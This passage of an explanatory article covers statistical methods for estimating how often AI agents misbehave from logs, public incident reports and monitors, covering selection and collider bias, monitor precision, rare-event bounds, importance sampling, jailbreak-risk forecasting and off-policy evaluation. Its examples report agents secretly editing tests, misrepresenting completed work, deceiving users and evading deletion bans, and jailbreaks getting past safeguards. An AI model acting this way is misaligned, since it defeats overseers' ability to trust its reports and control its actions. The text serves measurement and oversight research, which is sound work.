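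Later counts give another reason for caution. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs a Loss of Control Observatory based on posts on X. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. That is about as many as the study found in the 32 days to 12 March. If the observatory has counted in the same way throughout, reports must have fallen by nearly half between the end of the study and June, then recovered. Changes in what people notice and post could produce that pattern, whereas steadily worsening models or steadily growing use would not. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and news of it may have led users to watch their own agents more closely.

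#### How the researchers reply

Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede most of these points. They write that the rise could come from more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting or a change in how readily models misbehave, and they call for further work to separate these causes.

They also argue that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. Many users do not recognise what they have seen, and many professionals may not share it. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the more than 1,600 cases the observatory recorded this year, so the observatory probably misses much of what happens in hospitals, schools and government offices. This is good reason to believe that the total is too low, but it does not show that the trend is accurate, because an undercount preserves a trend only if the share of incidents recorded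 stays the same.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues' most interesting defence of their data is an analogy with drug safety. In Britain, patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. Nobody can verify every report, but together the reports are still useful. The researchers want to use their own data similarly, to generate hypotheses, follow trends and spot sudden increases that deserve investigation.

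The analogy with reports of drug side effects works well for suggesting hypotheses and spotting sudden increases. A cluster of reports about agents that evade a ban on deleting files is a good reason to test agents for it, even if nobody knows the rate. The analogy works less well for long-term trends, because outsiders do not know how many runs an agent has done, whereas a medicines regulator can find out roughly how many people take a drug. Patients can also usually feel a side effect, but a user whom an agent successfully deceives does not know there is anything to report.

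The researchers recommend combining their data with experiments and with developers' internal monitoring, which could supply base rates. Their conclusions are strongest when they use a single case to prove that a behaviour can occur outside the laboratory, provided that the case is authentic and they have understood it correctly.

### When selection creates a pattern

Selection can also make two features seem related when they are not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that it is hard to verify whether the more severe harms in their data resulted from strategic scheming. For instance, an agent that wiped a user's hard drive may have misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache. A reader might conclude from such data that agents which conceal things rarely do serious damage.

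But the same pattern could arise from how users decide what to post. Suppose an agent did something its user did not want in 10,000 cases. One in ten caused severe harm and one in ten involved visible concealment, which was equally common in severe and mild cases. Users post 20% of the cases with at least one of these features, because those make a good story, and 1% of the rest.

| Type of case | All cases | Posted cases |
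|---|---|---|
| Severe harm and concealment | 100 | 20 |
| Severe harm only | 900 | 180 |
| Concealment only | 900 | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 81 |

Concealment occurs in 10% of cases overall, both with and without severe harm. Among posted cases, it still occurs in 10% of those with severe harm (20 of 200), but in 69% of those without (180 of 261). Someone who studied only the posts would find that concealment and severe harm seldom go together, although neither affects the other. A mild case needs some other feature to make it worth posting, and in this example that feature is usually concealment.

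Statisticians call this collider bias. Severe harm and concealment both affect whether a case is posted, so posting is a collider, meaning a common effect. Looking only at posted cases, which is called conditioning on the collider, creates the distortion, and an analyst who has only the posts cannot undo it without information about the cases that nobody posted. A confounder is a common cause, and the distortion it creates can be removed by restricting the data. When task difficulty made the programmer's sentence look harmful, for example, the developer could have removed the distortion by comparing runs of equal difficulty.

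The researchers' explanation may well be right, since an agent can wipe a drive by accident and doesn't need to conceal anything to do it. But the posts alone are not enough to distinguish that explanation from a selection effect. A developer can have the same problem with her own logs if her monitor flags runs for either large deletions or suspicious wording and she studies only the flagged runs.

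### Who is missing from developers' logs

A developer can look for incidents in her own logs without waiting for users to notice and post them, and she knows how many runs her model has done. Her logs therefore avoid the two largest problems with public reports, but her researchers may be allowed to study only part of the traffic.

Williams and colleagues are unusually clear about what they left out. Their main experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users do not want to keep, and all traffic from OpenAI's employees. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations; the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products; and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.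 They dropped conversations with attached files because their software could not process them.

The test-editing run would very probably be missing from this data. The researchers would have excluded it if the programmer used Codex, or another company's coding tool that reaches the model through the API, or if she attached the test file in ordinary ChatGPT. It would appear only if she pasted her code into a normal chat and had not opted out. A conversation that a user deletes may also disappear before anyone can study it, depending on how long the company keeps deleted data.

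These exclusions could distort a rate in either direction. People may turn to a temporary chat for a medical or legal problem, where a model might be more careful or make more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that the included conversations make up 80% of traffic and that the model misreports its work in 10 of every 100,000 responses in them. If the rate in the excluded 20% is 60 per 100,000, the overall rate is 20, twice what the researchers measured. If the excluded rate is zero, the overall rate is 8. Researchers can't tell from the 1.3 million included conversations which of these is closer to the truth.

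Many of the gaps exist for good reason. A company that promises not to use a customer's conversations has to keep that promise, even when the conversations would improve its safety research. Other sources fill only some of the gaps. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers employees, whom Williams and colleagues left out, but people who build AI models are unlikely to use an agent as a bank or a school would. Outside researchers can use public collections such as WildChat in place of company logs, but those collections have their own selection effects.

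Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic, and the same limit applies to their test of the method. They compared their forecast rates for a new model with the rates measured after its release, but both came from traffic with the same exclusions. A close match is therefore evidence that the forecasts work for ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attachments, but much weaker evidence that they work for coding agents or business customers, whose conversations were excluded from both sets of rates.

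## How should a rate be read when misbehaviour is rare?

Even a developer who is allowed to study all of her traffic needs a monitor to label it, because nobody can read ten million responses. If the behaviour is rare enough, almost all of the monitor's flags can be false positives, even if it correctly passes 99.9% of harmless responses.

To see why, call the base rate b, the monitor's recall r, and its false-positive rate f, which is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The monitor correctly flags a share b × r of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Its precision is therefore

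precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose an agent secretly alters a test in 1 of every 100,000 responses, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ten million responses contain 100 true cases, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless responses. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer sampling flags at random would read more than a hundred, on average, for each true case. A developer who published the flag rate as the rate of misbehaviour would report about 101 cases per 100,000 responses, roughly 100 times the true rate.

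For half of the flags to be right, the monitor could flag only 90 harmless responses in the ten million, a false-positive rate of nine in a million. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 cases but raised the same number of false alarms would still have a precision of only 1%.

The same monitor would have much higher precision for more common behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 misrepresented the work it had completed in about 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses and produced disallowed extremist content in 4.6. If those were the true base rates, the monitor's precision would be 70% for misrepresented work and 4% for extremist content.

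OpenAI's own graders must raise far fewer false alarms than that in the rarest categories. The grader for extremist content flagged only 0.1 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, so it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless response in a million. This limits the false-positive rate but doesn't establish the grader's precision, because all of those flags could be mistakes.

### Correcting a rate for the monitor's errors

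A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can work backwards from the flag rate, q, to the base rate. Since q = b·r + (1 − b)·f,

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 0.1009%, so b is 0.0009% divided by 89.9%, which gives the correct 1 in 100,000. But this calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f, the false-positive rate, causes a large error in b. If the developer believes f is 0.095% when it is really 0.1%, she gets 6.6 cases per 100,000. If she believes it is 0.105%, she gets a negative number. She would struggle to measure f precisely enough to avoid such errors. In a test on 10,000 harmless responses, she would expect ten false flags, give or take three, so her estimate of f could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%.

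It is usually better to check the flags by hand, because false alarms then drop out and only recall needs a correction:

true cases = confirmed flags / recall

Dividing the 90 confirmed flags by 0.9 gives 100 cases. If 10,090 flags are too many to read, the developer can check a random 1,000, expect to confirm about nine, and scale up to an estimate of 90 true flags, with a standard error of about 30. A second monitor could also recheck the flags. If it kept 90% of the true cases and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, 81 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and one language model given two different sets of instructions may well flag the same harmless text both times.

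Error rates measured in a laboratory may not hold in real traffic. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes, which are classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes misclassified some honest text as deceptive when it shared surface features with deceptive text. Role-play, villainous characters and high-stakes vocabulary can all trigger such a probe, and all three are common when people write fiction with a chatbot.

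The choice of judge also matters when misbehaviour is not rare. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical responses from experiments on emergent misalignment, where narrow extra training makes a model misbehave more widely. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which language model judged the responses and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. A developer who changed her monitor between two releases could therefore measure a threefold rise in misbehaviour even if the model's behaviour had not changed. Using one monitor for both releases avoids this, though the monitor may still make more mistakes on the new model because its writing style is different.

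#### Why recall is harder to measure

The developer can find false alarms by checking the flagged responses, but missed cases are harder to find because nothing marks them. In the example, there are ten missed cases among almost ten million unflagged responses, so she would have to read about a million of those at random to expect to find one.

She can instead plant known cases in the data and count how many the monitor flags. This measures recall for the kind of case she knows how to write, and an agent's own concealed edits may look different. She can also compare the monitor with users' reports, as OpenAI did with its employees' reports. If users had reported 60 genuine cases and the monitor had flagged 54 of them, its recall would appear to be 90%. The true figure may well be lower, because well-hidden edits tend to escape both the users and the monitor.

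If the monitor's recall is really 30%, the 90 confirmed cases imply a total of 300 rather than 100, and the developer couldn't tell from the list of flags. The developer can therefore defend "at least 90 confirmed cases in ten million responses" much more easily than "one in 100,000".

### When nobody has seen a case

If the developer checks n responses and finds no cases, the rate may be zero or merely too low for the sample to reveal. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with an empty result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is

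upper bound ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, finding no cases in 10,000 responses puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were that high, ten million responses would include about 3,000 cases.

The rule assumes that the developer would recognise every case of misbehaviour in the sample. If her monitor catches a share r of true cases (its recall), the bound becomes 3/(n·r). A recall of 90% hardly changes the bound, but a recall of 10% makes it ten times as high. If she has no idea what the recall is, she has no bound. The responses must also be independent draws from the traffic she is measuring. Ten thousand responses from a single long project give much weaker evidence than ten thousand from different users.

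Williams and colleagues made a more cautious version of this calculation for GPT-5.4. Before looking at the results, they predicted that ordinary ChatGPT traffic would contain no new type of misalignment above a certain rate. For a sample of about 700,000 responses, the rule of three would put that rate at 0.43 per 100,000, assuming that a single example is enough for the audit to notice a new behaviour. They assumed only that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. These two conditions raise the threshold to 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Across ten such types, the chance of missing at least one is no more than 5%.

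The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers assume it would have caught any type with ten examples, but they acknowledge that support for this is limited, because they could test the audit's sensitivity on only one new behaviour, which was relatively common. In a service that handles a billion responses a day, a behaviour just below the ten-example threshold would still occur more than 28,000 times daily.

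A rate of zero also makes comparisons difficult, because researchers cannot divide by it. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N responses. For no cases in 700,000 responses, it gives 0.07 per 100,000. This is a convenient substitute for zero, but the highest plausible rate is six times as high.

Rates based on very small counts also call for caution. If a sample contains one case, the number expected from the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. The figure of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5's extremist content is probably based on one or two cases, since the whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

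Even a million conversations can be too few to reveal a catastrophic failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. The developer would need about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

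### Sampling where cases are more likely

One remedy is stratified sampling, in which the developer divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples more heavily from those where misbehaviour is likely. To correct for the uneven sampling, she weights each case she finds by the number of responses it represents.

Suppose an analyst runs a lightweight classifier on ten million responses, and it marks 100,000 as suspicious. She reads 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 9.9 million. Each suspicious response she reads represents 20, and each of the others represents 1,980. If she finds four cases of misbehaviour among the suspicious responses she reads, she estimates that the suspicious group contains 80. A plain random sample of 10,000 responses would probably have contained no cases.

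But she found no cases among the 5,000 ordinary responses, and by the rule of three, their rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000. Across 9.9 million responses, that allows almost 6,000 cases. The method has improved her estimate for the suspicious group, but she still knows very little about the rest, so the reliability of her total depends on how strong her reason is for believing that the classifier misses very little.

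OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for evaluating safety. The classifiers are simple models that turn embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, into probabilities. The word "recursively" suggests that the labels from one round help to choose the data for the next. Such a search can find examples efficiently, but an investigator can estimate a rate from them only by knowing how likely the search was to select each response.

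#### Borrowing a less safe model

The techniques so far look for rare cases among recorded responses, but an investigator can also sample new responses to a single prompt, where the behaviour may also be very rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

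The second figure is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. For Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged at least one response to only 17.9% of requests, so its false alarms must be considerably rarer than one in 10,000, at least on the kind of refusal Olmo writes.

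Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers use importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and give each harmful one a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For k responses, the estimated rate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels response xᵢ harmful and 0 if it does not, p is the original model's probability of writing that response, and q is the unsafe version's. Suppose that 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and that the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. They count for 0.001 each, or 0.05 together, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 responses would usually have found none.

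Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by recording the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and subtracting the safe average from the unsafe average. Adding this difference while the model writes makes harmful responses more common. If they add too much, however, the unsafe version writes things that the original almost never would, and a few responses with huge weights dominate the estimate. They therefore limit how much the two models differ, for example by having the unsafe version write only the opening of a response and the original write the rest. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

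This method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was similar for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and the method helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response. It therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000 but provides little evidence for much smaller ones, such as the 5 in a trillion that the researchers report for one model and one question. The formula is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. But if the unsafe version rarely produces the original's typical failure, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one far too high.

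The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate more than they would in ordinary sampling. A harmless response that both models are equally likely to write has a weight of 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such response among the 500, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true rate in the example.

For someone interested in traffic, the most useful finding may be how much a prompt's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million when they asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when they asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". This was the worst of the 25 versions, so the typical change was smaller, but a precise rate for one prompt is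 still a poor guide to what happens when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words.

The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. The experiments covered single responses from models that do not write out their reasoning first. Conversations with several turns would also require a simulated user.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe variant of the model, reasoning that AI companies usually have versions with less safety training. They blend the two models' scores for each possible next word, producing a series of models between the safe and the unsafe one. They then measure the failure rate for blends that fail often and extrapolate to the original model. For the small model Qwen 3 4B, they report needing 30 times fewer responses than with ordinary sampling.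 The method assumes that the failure rate changes smoothly along the series, including where failures are too rare to measure. One reader objected that the unsafe variant could learn to give a single word a score so extreme that it outweighed the other model's scores, which would make the blends useless as a guide.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An unsafe variant helps an investigator measure the risk of prompts she already has, but real users will also send riskier prompts than any in her sample. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a jailbreak, a prompting technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after people have tried it a million times.

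Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from the prompts that came closest to causing one. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. These estimates can distinguish a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure from one with a 1 in a billion chance, even if neither has yet produced a failure. They then look at how quickly the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

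Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 10⁻²·⁷ and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could then expect a deployment with 100,000 to include one that elicits the misbehaviour about once in 60 attempts.

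The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the relationship is a straight line.

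Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, which matters because underestimates create false confidence.

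Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, such as an instruction for making chlorine gas. Researchers can calculate this without generating any responses, but a model can give the same instruction in many other words. A smaller experiment generated real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

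Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A company can get closer to this by taking its test prompts from recent traffic. The researchers also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning of how near the model is to a failure. But real prompts still move away from the test prompts, because attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working and people put a more capable model to new uses. The researchers also tested their forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. Each forecast is fitted to ten points, so chance variation in those points affects it more with every further tenfold extension.

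The computation needed to estimate each elicitation probability is easier to reduce, and Jones and colleagues proposed doing so with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues have since combined the two ideas. They estimated the risk of all 7,725 reworded requests, used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found that the predictions were reliable. This was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and nearly every original request had reworded versions in both. The developer of a coding agent would need the prediction to hold for projects unlike any in her sample.

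## Why can logs alone not show what caused a behaviour?

Even an exact rate does not show what caused a behaviour, partly because a log normally holds only one response to each context. Suppose a developer has a perfect monitor and finds that her agent tampered with a test in 0.09% of ten million responses, or 9,000 cases. Every context might carry the same 0.09% chance, or one context in every thousand might carry a 90% chance and the others none. Because each context gets a single yes-or-no label, both possibilities would produce about 9,000 cases with the same random variation, and no statistic calculated from the labels could distinguish them.

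The two possibilities need different fixes. If every context carries the same small risk, there is no trigger to find, and the developer has to retrain the model or check every change to a test file. If a few contexts carry nearly all the risk, something in them triggers the behaviour. It might be a tool that returns garbled test results, and repairing that tool could remove almost every case.

She could find out by replaying 100 of the recorded cases ten times each. She would expect to see the behaviour about once in the 1,000 new responses if the risk is even across prompts, and about 900 times if it is concentrated in a few. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in the few prompts most likely to elicit a behaviour, so the second result would not be surprising.

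Logs help somewhat when many users send nearly the same context, because the cases then cluster. If most of the 9,000 cases came from one popular project template, the developer would know to investigate that template. But the template might be popular with people who have difficult tasks, and the difficulty might be what causes the behaviour.

### A misleading total

In the first invented example of confounding, the programmer's sentence about the tests had no effect, and task difficulty made it look harmful. Confounding can also make a helpful instruction look harmful. Here are another 2,000 invented runs, in which programmers again add "all tests must pass" mostly when the task is hard:

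| Tasks | Test edits with the instruction | Test edits without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90 of 900 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Easy | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

Test editing is less common with the instruction on both hard and easy tasks. Its overall rate is still three times as high with the instruction, because it is more common on hard tasks, which make up 90% of the runs with the instruction and 10% of the runs without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

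The developer can adjust for this by calculating the rates for hard and easy tasks separately, then averaging them using the same mix of tasks with and without the instruction. If half the tasks are hard and half easy, the rate is 5.5% with the instruction and 7% without it. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could easily be chance. The misleading difference in the totals is 6.1 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which would pass any ordinary significance test. Significance tests can't detect the confounding because they measure only random error.

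Adjustment also requires knowing which variables to adjust for. Suppose the log has no label for difficulty, so the developer splits the runs by whether the agent's first repair failed. If the instruction makes first repairs fail more often, because the agent now has to satisfy every test instead of one, those failures are part of how the instruction leads to test editing. Splitting the runs by them would hide that part of the effect. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the right figures to compare would be the totals, 9.1% and 3.0%, even though the table would contain the same numbers as before.

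The developer therefore cannot determine from the counts alone which variables to adjust for. This is an example of Pearl's point about seeing and doing, which *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states formally.

### When observation can identify a cause

Observation can identify causes under certain conditions. *C3T* (2026), which studies how conversations on social media change in tone, lists the usual ones: the investigator must have measured every confounder (conditional ignorability), similar cases must occur both with and without the treatment (positivity), and the treatment must be well defined (consistency).

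Confounders look easier to measure in AI traffic than in medicine. A doctor may choose a drug because a patient looks frail and never record that reason. A language model's only information about a request is its context, which a company can store in full. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider it natural to assume that a stateless model's output depends on its input and internal randomness, not on who is asking.

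But a developer who adjusts for the whole context will never find two runs that differ only in the sentence about the tests, because no two programmers send the same files, error messages and requests. She has to reduce each context to a few features, such as difficulty, length and programming language, and any feature she leaves out may be a confounder. *C3T* cites research showing that the rest of a text's wording can bias an estimate of one element's effect. For example, programmers who insist that all tests pass may also forbid the agent to ask questions, and the ban might be what leads it to edit a test.

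Positivity, also called overlap, is often weak in traffic. Only 100 of the hard runs in the table lacked the instruction, and most of the uncertainty in the adjusted difference comes from them. If the company puts the instruction in the system prompt of every run, the log contains no information about its effect.

Overlap fails for contexts that have never occurred. Suppose the company is considering letting its agent publish code without human review. No recorded run includes that permission, so no adjustment can estimate what the agent would do with it. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) calls logged feedback partial because nobody sees the results of prompts the system did not choose. The developer can extrapolate from runs where the agent could edit code but not publish it. Her forecast then depends on how similar she believes the two situations are, and more runs without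 the permission would not test that belief.

The treatment is also hard to define. "All tests must pass" may cover messages ranging from "please check the tests" to "don't come back until everything is green". An estimate that pools them describes the average effect of the wordings users happened to choose, which may not be the effect of any single wording. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) argues that conversations contain several plausible causes, and that researchers need to distinguish the one their design manipulates from the one they want to draw conclusions about. For example, a developer interested in "pressure" has to decide whether she means a sentence, a tone or an hour of growing impatience.

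### Users who react and prompts that change

Conversation logs are also hard to interpret because users respond to what the model does. Suppose that runs containing the message "stop changing my tests" have far more test edits than other runs. The message probably did not cause the extra edits, because programmers write it after they have seen an edit. The developer can count only the edits made after the message, but she still has to account for the earlier one. An agent that has changed one test may be more likely to change another, in which case its own earlier behaviour is a confounder.

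Even a simple trend in logs can have several explanations. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025), seven students used a health coach based on a language model. The average rating fell from 4.36 out of 5 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. The coach may have become worse as its context grew. But long conversations may also be the ones in which the user has not yet got a good answer, and some users may have contributed more late turns than others.

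The company may also change something that users never see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025, after which Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An analyst who had only the users' messages and Grok's replies would see Grok's behaviour change suddenly, with no cause in the data. To explain the change, she would need to know which system prompt Grok had in each conversation.

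Logs can show when a behaviour changed without showing which change to the model caused it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became sycophantic. OpenAI suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have contributed to the problem in combination. Comparing conversations from before and after the update could show that the update was responsible, but not which of those changes was, because users received them all at once.

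### Natural experiments

Companies often release a change to some users before others, and an investigator can use the delay to estimate its effect. If programmers in Canada get an agent with a new rule in May and everyone else gets it in June, she can measure how much the agent's behaviour changed in Canada in May and subtract how much it changed in the other countries, which didn't have the rule yet. This method is called difference-in-differences. Canadian programmers may have harder tasks than the rest, but the subtraction removes the resulting gap in behaviour if it stays constant over time.

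*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses a release limited to certain countries. The petition site Change.org tested an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain, Canada and some other countries from April to September 2023, then launched it fully there in October. A comparison of changes across countries indicated that the tool altered the text of petitions but did not improve their results.

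The method needs two assumptions, which *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) sets out for its own staggered comparison. Parallel trends means both groups would have moved in the same way without the change. No anticipation means nobody reacted before the change took effect. Canadian programmers might have reacted early if they had read about the new rule in April.

*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows why a comparison group matters. It measures visits from ChatGPT to web pages, some of which had been optimised to attract them. Visits rose by a factor of 38.2 between the lowest and highest days of 2026, but the highest day was a brief spike. From January to May, monthly visits to the optimised pages rose by a factor of 6.1. Visits to the other pages rose by a factor of 3.5 over the same period, because ChatGPT was sending more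 people to websites in general. Dividing 6.1 by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.75 as the effect of optimisation.

The 1.75 is much more credible than 38.2, but some of it may reflect an earlier trend. In the same data, the optimised pages received slightly fewer visits than the others in July 2025 and twice as many by October, so the two groups were already diverging months before the period in which the study measures the effect.

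### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy, a rule for choosing actions, to estimate how another policy would have performed. Suppose that the developer's software sometimes adds the reminder "do not change existing tests" to the agent's context. It decides at random, with a probability of 20% on hard tasks and 80% on easy ones, and she wants to know how often the agent would edit tests if it always received the reminder. Her log contains 1,000 hard runs and 1,000 easy ones:

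| Tasks | Runs with the reminder | Test edits | Weight of each run | Weighted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 12 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 60 |
| Easy | 800 | 8 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 10 |

Simply counting the runs with the reminder gives 20 edits in 1,000, or 2%, which is too low because most of those runs were easy. Each hard run with the reminder has to stand for five hard runs, and each easy one for one and a quarter. The weighted total is 70 edits in 2,000 runs, or 3.5%. The general formula is that of importance sampling, with two policies in place of the two models:

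(1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the agent edited a test in run i and 0 otherwise, xᵢ is the context, aᵢ is what the software did, and π and π₀ are the new and old policies. Runs without the reminder get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never produce them.

This causal estimate from logs is valid because the software decided at random, with known probabilities, when to add the reminder. The log is therefore the record of an experiment. If programmers had made that decision, the developer would have to estimate the probabilities from the features she had recorded, and unmeasured confounders would again be a problem.

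As in importance sampling, a few huge weights can dominate the estimate. If the software had added the reminder to only one hard run in 1,000, a single edit in that run would raise the estimate by 50 percentage points. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that the policy that generated the logs greatly affects accuracy, even with the same estimator. Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it.

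Long agent runs make this worse, because the weights for successive choices multiply. If the software makes 20 choices in a run, each with a probability of one half, a run that matches the new policy throughout has a weight of about a million. Ozolcer and Bae therefore evaluated one turn at a time and do not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

Their study of the health coach shows how fragile the results can be. They had to reconstruct the coach's probabilities from the log before estimating how it would do if it always or never used tools such as web search. Always using tools had the higher combined score, 0.30 against 0.04, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. It did slightly worse on both of the separately reported components, objective results and user satisfaction. The combined score weights these components differently for people with high and low health literacy,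 so the ranking depended on the weighting. The estimates also suggested that heavy tool use harmed people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but this is still a hypothesis to test because the study had only seven users spread over four groups.

Larger systems can have the same problem when the options perform similarly. *Beyond IPS* (2026) used logs to compare six policies for ranking advertisements. The estimated winner beat the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples, so *Beyond IPS* recommended testing the candidates on live traffic.

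#### What a confounded log can add

Standard off-policy evaluation assumes that outcomes are unconfounded once the analyst knows the context. Jin and Syrgkanis study a case where this assumption fails because users choose the model. Programmers with difficult repositories may prefer a particular coding assistant, and that assistant's repairs may then fail more often because the repositories are difficult.

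Their solution replays the stored contexts to find what each model would have produced, and runs a small experiment that assigns models at random to find how users score such outputs. Under their assumptions, the expected score of model a in context x is the average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that the model produces in replay, where r(x, m) is the average score that users in the experiment give output m in context x. The log is not needed to identify this quantity, but it can make the estimate more precise.

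A biased log can be more useful than a very small unbiased experiment. In one test, Jin and Syrgkanis built artificial logs and experiments from 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. They measured regret, the gap in score between the model that a method recommended and the best one available. With 20 randomised scores and 2,000 log records, regret was 0.0170 using only the experiment and 0.0128 using only the confounded log. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone did slightly better than the log, at 0.0121. However, the developer can't know how large the log's bias is without some randomised data to compare it with. Their method also covers only single responses, because in a longer exchange the user's hidden traits influence what the model sees next.

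### The model's own explanation

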